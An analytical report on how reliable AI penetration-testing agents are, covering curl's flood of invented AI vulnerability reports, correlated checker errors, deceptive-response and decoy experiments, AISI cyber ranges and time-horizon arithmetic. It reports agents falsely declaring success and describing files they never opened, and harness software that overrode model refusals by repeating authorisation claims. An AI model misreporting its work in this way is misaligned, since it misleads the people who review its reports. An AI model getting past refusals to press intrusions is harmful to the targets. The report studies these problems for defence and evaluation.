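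XBOW, the commercial testing system that topped HackerOne's leaderboard, had to prove flaws on other companies' live websites. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes a validator for claims that an attacker could make a website run a foreign script in a visitor's browser. The validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work on the system, has argued that nobody should trust a language model's claim that a flaw exists. But by XBOW's own account, some of its validators use a language model.

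XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published what became of most of them.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative", meaning that the owner took no action | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| No decision yet | 158 |

The company wrote that the owners had confirmed every submission, but its own figures contradict this. The owners accepted 433 (64%) of the 678 reports that were neither duplicates nor undecided. Not all of the remaining 36% were false, because many of the "informative" reports concerned kinds of flaw excluded by the owners' rules, which an intruder can ignore. But XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them, and the company didn't say how many they held back. The 64% therefore measures the software and its reviewers together, and the validators alone may have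 done worse.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early attempts to have models such as GPT-4 read the browser's code and point out weaknesses. The models raised so many false alarms that Mozilla couldn't use them at scale. In its later system, the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and the system discards those the test doesn't confirm. Mozilla used this system with Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 unknown flaws in one version of Firefox, The Decoder reported. That count includes only flaws confirmed by a test, so it doesn't show how many false leads the model produced.

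Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that the filter is extremely reliable when there is a "clearly defined success condition" to test against. Memory-handling errors are especially easy to test this way. An attack agent has an equally clear success condition when it tries to log in or break in, but not when it has to decide whether the defenders are watching.

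### What unproved reports cost the curl project

The curl project is an example of people having to check results themselves. curl is a free program for transferring data, and its maintainers estimate that it has more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and servers. The project used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. During 2025, AI made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist, and the project received large numbers of these reports.

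Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several ways of stopping unreliable AI-generated vulnerability reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to LWN. Banning offenders achieved little, since they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the beginning of February 2026, the project stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

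The reports did so much harm because the people who sent them left the work of checking to others. Willison (2026) quotes Mozilla's developers as saying that prompting a model to find a "problem" takes little effort, while responding to the result takes a lot of time and work. GitHub now asks for a working demonstration with every report to its own reward programme, which shifts that work back to the sender. Attackers can't leave the checking to strangers because the reports come from their own agents, but this also lets them require a demonstration from the start.

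The reports to curl improved abruptly from March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share that were real vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, slightly above the 2024 level, before the flood. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In November he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI tools now often supplied good software for reproducing the problem, which used to be a difficult part of reporting.

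The maintainers' work still increased. In the spring, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that more than one report arrived each day and that he spent almost all his days on them. Besides verifying each claim, he had to judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a description. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. Since October 26, they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly because they hope others will help.

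Most of the remaining disagreements between the AI tools and the maintainers concern how serious a fault is. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. As Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts, the maintainers confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last one had the matter backwards, and its proposed repair would have created the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real fault, but only 11% described a vulnerability. (The project had also become stricter about what it counts as one.)

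A test program can show that curl has a fault, but whether the fault endangers anyone depends on how people use curl. Many of the AI-written reports relied on combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use, and the maintainers have to judge whether those faults matter. An attacker doesn't have to make that judgement, because if the fault never occurs on the target's machines, the agent's attack fails.

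The most serious report of the year was easier to confirm. In September, Anthropic's scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. The report included a complete demonstration that the maintainers could run, and they confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg still thinks that a real attack would rarely succeed, because it depends on many details of the victim's machine, and that an attempt would most likely cause a crash. An attacker can prove that a flaw exists on a prepared machine without being detected, but has to take the greater risk of trying it on the target to find out whether it works there.

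### Why a second opinion from the same model adds little

Where a demonstration is impossible, an attacker might ask the model to check its own claims. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent the maintainers its report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" that only the model had confirmed. After several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug.

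A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each pass 10% of false results. If their errors are independent, the second passes 10% of the false results that the first missed, so 1% of all false results get past both. If they make the same errors, 10% still get past both.

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of the first checker's mistakes that the second simply repeats, and suppose that it judges the others independently. If the two checkers pass false results at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, then

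false results that pass both = *f*₁ × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*₂)

If an agent and its checker are each wrong 10% of the time and share half of their mistakes, 5.5% of all results are false and still pass the check. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 1%. Sharing mistakes therefore halves the benefit of checking and leaves more than five times as many false results.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, August 2026), a review of AI penetration testing, applies the same reasoning to tests of AI products in which software tries to make a chatbot break its rules and a scorer decides whether it succeeded. The review assumes that 5% of attempts succeed, and that a simple scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the scorer would flag 45 real successes and 285 failures, a precision of 14%. The review then adds a second judge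 that approves 85% of the real successes it sees and 10% of the false ones.

| | Real successes left | False ones left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Scorer and independent judge | about 38 | about 29 | 57% |

If the judge makes exactly the same errors as the scorer, precision stays at 14%. Even the independent judge wrongly rejects about 7 of the 45 real successes. These figures all follow from assumed error rates, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure any particular model. Noumi and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Their testing software reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals in which the chatbot had quoted the forbidden phrase.

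Two copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes because they learned from the same data. They may also work from the same incomplete evidence. Noumi and colleagues describe a long test in which their own agent confidently reported on files it had never opened. The records from the early stages no longer fitted into the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, and a model can't distinguish missing records from records that never existed. Asking it whether it was sure would not have restored them. A second model that reads only the first one's summary also lacks the original records. The target's text can also contain instructions for the checking model, so the defender may be able to influence the verdict.

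Noumi and colleagues recommend a second checker that differs from the first in a way that matters, such as by using a model from another company, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. A login attempt meets that standard well because the server's response doesn't depend on any model's assessment, though the server's owner can control it.

### When the target's answers are false

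In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a target gives false evidence. They had five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, look for flaws in a deliberately insecure practice web shop. They placed software between the agent and the shop that could change a response after the shop had carried out the request. The flaw still worked, but the agent saw an altered response. They matched each of these runs with one that had true responses, which gave 225 pairs.

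A flaw counted as verified only if the agent had obtained real evidence of it and reported it, and the recorded steps supported the report.

| Flaw in the shop | What the agent saw instead | Verified with true responses | Verified with false responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can slip commands into the shop's database | A failed login or an empty search, every time the software recognised an attempt | 44% | 0% |
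| The token that a user receives at login contains a scrambled password | A first token without the password; later tokens were genuine | 84% | 58.7% |
| One customer can read another's shopping basket | The agent's own basket, empty, on the first two attempts; the third response was true | 45.3% | 40% |

Agents often recovered when repeating a step could get them a true response, but all five models failed in every run when the false answer came back every time. In the database test, the typical agent took 14 more actions than in the matching run with true responses, and many of the extra actions were repeats. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a substantially different approach but never found proof, although the software had left one working route unaltered. Chen and colleagues also ran 18 further pairs with twice the time. The agents reported the flaw in the shop's search function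 in 15 of the 18 runs with true responses and clearly reported it in none of the runs with false ones.

These false responses produced false negatives, which an approval point doesn't catch. It's also unclear whether human testers would have done better, since the experiment included none. The runs were short, with at most 40 actions in the database and token tests.

The method is of limited use as a defence, because a defender who knows exactly which responses would reveal a flaw could usually repair the flaw instead. Decoys don't require that knowledge. A server that no employee uses, or a password that raises an alarm when somebody tries it, can be a decoy if it exists only to look useful to an intruder. Harmless events can cause most of an ordinary intrusion detector's alarms, as Axelsson's calculation showed, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to touch a decoy, so most of its alarms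 are real.

Decoys make checking a claim risky, because using one sets off an alarm. Suppose an agent finds 20 passwords, of which 15 are out of date, four work and one is a decoy. Testing the whole list takes only a minute or two, but is certain to set off the alarm. If the agent instead tries the passwords in random order and stops at the first one that works, it has a one in five chance of using the decoy first, because the decoy is as likely as each of the four working passwords to come up before the others. With three decoys and four working passwords, the chance rises to three in seven.

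The attacker can reduce the risk of setting off an alarm by testing fewer passwords, but this leaves some real ones unused. An operator who reads the list first reduces the risk only if they recognise a decoy without trying it. Some will, if the defender carelessly chose a name that looks too inviting. If the decoy is well made, the operator's approval delays the login without making an alarm less likely.

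## How often attack agents fail or report falsely

Most tests of attack agents measure the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker can't tell from that number whether an agent would succeed again, or whether to believe it when it reports a success.

### One success or success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds in 25% of its runs. A criminal who will settle for any one of ten companies has a good chance of getting in somewhere, but a spy agency that needs documents from all ten ministries on a list has almost none. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chances over *k* runs are

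at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

success every time = *p*ᵏ

| Success rate per run | At least one success in ten runs | Ten successes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | about one in a million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% hardly helps the criminal, who was already almost certain of one success, but it increases the agency's chance of success from one in a thousand to nine in ten.

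Runs are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Suppose instead that an agent can break into every company that uses a certain outdated program and into no others, and that one company in four uses it. The agent's average success rate is still 25%, but ten attempts on the same company will either all succeed or all fail, so repeating the attack is useless. Runs can also fail together because the model's provider has an outage, all the runs use the same flawed instructions, or a defender notices the first attempt and closes the way in. Attacking ten unrelated companies avoids the problem of an alerted defender, but not outages or flawed instructions.

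### Four hundred runs against one machine

Studies of attack agents typically run each model one to ten times, which is too few to show how much its results vary. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (Erdem, 2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak machine. The machine hosted a practice web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone in. A run was a full success if the agent exploited all three services within 25 turns.

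| How the run ended | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
| The model declared the attack complete too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| The model stopped within three turns | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The turns ran out | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |
| Service outages cut the run short | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

The four models failed in different ways. Gemini stopped early eight times because its first scan wrongly suggested that the machine was switched off, although it could usually break into that target. In 51 of Qwen's 52 false declarations, the agent had exploited one or two of the services, and in the other it had exploited none.

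GPT-4o-mini declared the attack complete in 28 runs but was right in only seven of them. In another 49 runs, it exploited all three services but carried on until its turns ran out. An operator who relied on its declarations would have missed 49 of the 56 real successes and accepted 21 false ones. Software could easily correct these declarations by counting the exploited services, because there were exactly three, but an intruder in an unfamiliar network usually has no known total to check against.

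Server outages cut short all 39 of Claude's failed runs, and the other 61 runs were full successes. The 61% success rate therefore mostly reflects how busy Anthropic's servers were. They were overloaded for part of the night and rejected 91 of the 1,135 requests, or 8%. The runs were not independent, because the rejections came in clusters. After one rejected request, the next failed 88% of the time. The agent exploited the database flaw in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the last 50. An attacker who started ten runs at a quiet hour might have seen all ten succeed, but few or none if they had started a few hours later.

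The cause of a failed run can be unclear even to the person who designed the test. In an earlier draft, Erdem mistook these rejections for the model refusing to attack on safety grounds, and corrected this after going through the logs.

The software around the models helped them a lot. It gave them instructions on which tools to use and in what order to attack. If a model refused at the start, the software repeated the claim that the test was authorised, and if a model repeated itself or stayed too long at one stage, the software prompted it to move on. Erdem acknowledges that this pushed the runs towards completion. The results therefore show what a model and some simple software can do without a person, rather than what the models would have done alone. The combination is more relevant to an attacker.

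The software also limited three of the four models to about the last five exchanges of each run, while Qwen saw the full history. Qwen tried passwords from the file server on the remote login in 57 runs, and Claude and Gemini never did. The shorter memory may explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o-mini had the same limit and reused passwords in 49 runs.

All four models are much less capable than those of December 2026, but the machine had simple, well-known flaws and nobody defended it. We therefore can't use these success rates to estimate how often current attacks on real companies succeed, which could be more or less often.

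### False findings on a university network

Erdem had planted the flaws himself, so he knew what the agents should find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional testers with several agents on a large research university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The team built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

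The counts of valid reports below follow from the totals and percentages that Lin and colleagues give for each tester.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
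| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |

About a third of the agents' reports were false, compared with 3% of the professionals', and eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck during reconnaissance. The better version of ARTEMIS still came second overall, ahead of nine professionals, under a scoring formula that rewarded difficult and serious findings and did not penalize false ones.

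Trying a password is the right way to check whether it works, but an agent can misread the result. In one of the false reports, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the web server's code for a successful request and reported that it had logged in, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the page would be unlikely to make this mistake. It would probably have done an intruder little harm, because it would have become obvious as soon as the agent tried to use the account.

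The cheaper version of ARTEMIS made more false reports but still cost less per valid finding. It used GPT-5 and cost about $18 an hour, while the version that used a mix of models cost $59. If those rates applied throughout the ten hours that counted, each valid finding cost about $30 from the cheaper version and $66 from the other. Someone also has to check the reports, 11 from each version. With checking included, the cheaper version still costs less per valid finding unless checking a report costs more than about $58, or nearly an hour of a professional tester's time at the $60 rate in the paper. However, the more expensive version's findings were more serious, which could easily justify the difference.

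The agents also missed flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web interface that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. ARTEMIS reported minor faults on the same device and moved on. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints, it found this flaw and three others it had missed, which suggests that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers could not open its page.

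The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it. The samples are small and the models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. But the study is unusual because it counted false reports from both people and agents on the same real network.

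### From three runs in ten to twelve in twelve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures whether agents can carry out a whole intrusion on simulated company networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results from May, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives those for Zero Energy, a much harder range. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s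 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Reported in | Range | Model | Runs that finished the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
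| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the differences between models in April and May may be partly luck. Even twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove near-perfect reliability, because a model with a true rate of 78% would manage that about one time in 20. But luck can't explain why the two newer models solved Zero Energy in every run while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

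GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones in the summer, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But more attempts would probably have helped it little on Zero Energy, and the newer models didn't need them. Cheap retries help only when a model has some chance of success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that a long run on a range costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the saving is worthless if all 70 get stuck at the same step. AISI can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

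Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. The agents received a goal, administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and had to work out the rest. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The five hours in the title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is therefore not typical.)

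Neither range had people defending it. The Last Ones also had no defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and an error in the network's setup let the agents reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

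An agent that succeeds in every run on one network can still fail on other targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed. However, it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category.

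### Whether reliability improves with capability

The jump on AISI's ranges suggests that agents become reliable as they become more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is less encouraging about ordinary work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

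Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

This doesn't mean that agents fail as often as they did two years ago. If *s* is the share of the five runs that succeed, the study scores the consistency of a task as

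(2*s* − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from capability because a business wants to know what its software will do. An agent that fails all five runs therefore gets the full reliability score of 1, as does one that succeeds in all five. An agent that improves from no successes to three in five drops from 1 to 0.04, although any attacker would prefer the improved version. An attacker looking for a single success has less use for predictability.

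Their results on confidence are more relevant to whether people have to check an agent's work. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone find the failures. Recent models had become better at estimating their average success rate. On the general tasks, though, they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An attacker who wanted a person to review only the doubtful results could not rely on such a model to pick them out.

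AISI's separate tests of attack skills give a different picture. AISI had six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and so did GPT-5.5 once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process. (AISI also turns such results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.)

A likely reason for the difference is that an agent can often see whether a step in an attack has worked, so it can retry until one attempt succeeds. It then looks reliable to an observer, even if most of its attempts failed. An agent answering a question about an obscure fact gets no such signal, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

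Rabanser and colleagues tested only two sets of tasks, with one arrangement of tools for each, and none of the tasks was an attack. They also argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. That argument applies more to an airline that has to compensate customers for mistakes than to a criminal with many targets.

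### False successes and live defenders

Evaluators rarely measure how often an attack agent falsely claims success. AISI's headline results count completed runs and steps. Erdem recorded early declarations of completion but had no category for invented findings. The false reports on the university network came from 2025 models. We therefore don't know whether the agents that solved Zero Energy invented fewer results or tested more of them and threw out the false ones.

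A simulated network is a good place to measure how often attack agents fail or report falsely, because the network's builders can check whether a password is valid or a machine exists. In Erdem's runs, 25% of the successes that GPT-4o-mini announced were real, and it announced 13% of its real successes.

There is even less evidence on how agents perform against defenders who respond. The altered responses in *ATOBench* came from software in a practice shop, and the university's staff let through actions they would normally have stopped. On a range, an agent can make ten attempts against unchanged defences. On a real network, the first failure may lead the defenders to change passwords and watch more closely. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but only a 30% chance if the defenders shut it out after the first failure.

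## Whether errors add up over a long intrusion

An intrusion takes many steps, and an agent that rarely fails at any one of them may still fail somewhere along the way. Suppose an operation has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, and any failure ends the operation. Then

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish a 20-step operation 36% of the time and a 100-step operation 0.6% of the time. To finish half of its 100-step operations, it would have to get 99.3% of the steps right.

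By the same arithmetic, a small gain in the success rate per step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole intrusion. If the formula held for the 32 steps of AISI's range The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate per step would have needed to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4% for it to go from completing three runs in ten to completing six. The rise from no completed runs to all of them on Zero Energy may also reflect a much smaller improvement at each step.

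### What recovery changes

The formula treats every failed step as fatal, but an agent that gets an error message can usually try again. If it notices a share *d* of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success as before, then

success per step = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

If an agent gets 95% of steps right, notices 90% of its failures and retries those steps once with the same odds, its success rate per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 99.3%.

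| An agent that gets 95% of steps right at first | Success per step | Finishes 20 steps | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Notices 90% of failures, retries once | 99.3% | 86% | 48% |
| Notices 90% of failures, retries without limit | 99.5% | 90% | 59% |
| Notices 99% of failures, retries once | 99.7% | 94% | 74% |

With one retry, about 7 steps in 1,000 still fail, and the agent never detects 5 of those 7 failures, so detecting more failures helps more than allowing unlimited retries. Halving the basic error rate would also raise the 100-step success rate to about 74%, because it would halve the undetected errors.

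How many failures an agent notices depends on the kind of step. A failed login is obvious, but Gemini got no error message when its scan of Erdem's practice machine was wrong. The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the agent failed because it lacked the skill, it will probably fail again.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, compared about 30 failed runs from an old GPT-4 model with about 30 from a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action, but it still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

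### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

Counting steps is somewhat arbitrary, because the same intrusion could be 10 large steps or 100 small ones. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its evaluators time people on each task, run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

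In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the 50% horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are largely software work with checkable answers. Models did worse where success is harder to confirm. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

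An attacker who needs an agent to succeed more than half the time has to give it shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to estimate how much shorter. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the *p*ⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* hours then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

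success on a task of *t* hours = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *h* is the horizon at a 50% success rate, the horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's original paper found a larger gap, with the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and only 25 minutes for 80%. The table applies Ord's model and METR's pattern to a 27-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's type of curve and assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

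| Success rate | Task length under Ord's model | Task length under a METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

By either calculation, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person more than three days succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. But the 99% figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

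Length also seems to matter least among short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. If so, cutting a task from 23 minutes to 5 would make an agent little more reliable, and its failures on such tasks are caused by something other than accumulated errors.

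The 27-hour figure is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty, but the figures for how long tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these figures could plausibly change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would hardly change how fast they double.

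Real work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated 80% horizons from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and they were more than 30 times shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks. This is one commentator's comparison of quite different kinds of data, but an intrusion into an unfamiliar company is probably more like real work than like the benchmark tasks.

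### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord offered the constant failure rate as a rough pattern in one set of 170 tasks, and he didn't know whether it would hold elsewhere. He thought it suggested that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because they were better at correcting mistakes, or because the average mixed strong and weak performers.

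In later analyses that fitted more flexible curves to the data, the failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on, though less steeply for the best models than for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports these results but shows that they don't follow from the curves.

Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an agent can seem to become more careful during long tasks even when its failure rate on each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of 16-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on all tasks, doubling the length would have cut success from 25% to about 6%. Success falls more slowly here because nearly all the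 successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

METR runs each task six times, and the results confirm that an agent's chance of success varies a lot between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance had been 50% on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. An attacker therefore can't infer much from a 50% horizon about one particular target, where the agent's chance of success may be close to 0% or 100%.

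Repeated runs can also help separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. One analysis that Zhao cites used them to correct METR's data and found that the failure rate rises during a task. That analysis assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two reasoning models, which worked through steps that software could check, at one length and then at twice that length. In every experiment, the models made more mistakes on the shared first steps when the task was longer, and the extra text in the instructions was the largest single cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found that the failure rate rose as runs went on.

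If the rate does rise, Ord's model underestimates success on short tasks and overestimates it on very long ones. None of these studies followed an attack agent through an intrusion, so it's still unclear which pattern applies to intrusions.

### Horizons for attack tasks

Several groups have applied METR's method to offensive security. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a research note from July 2025, used five sets of security tasks. The best models then had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

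The firm Lyptus Research tested models on attack tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, reached about three hours at a 50% success rate. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, which at either study's pace would take far longer than the roughly seven months between the two measurements. The studies' tasks and methods probably differ too much for their results to form one trend.

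The amount of computing the evaluators allow also matters. Lyptus first limited each attempt to two million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the model's failed attempts with ten million tokens. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt itself, but an attacker can also retry.

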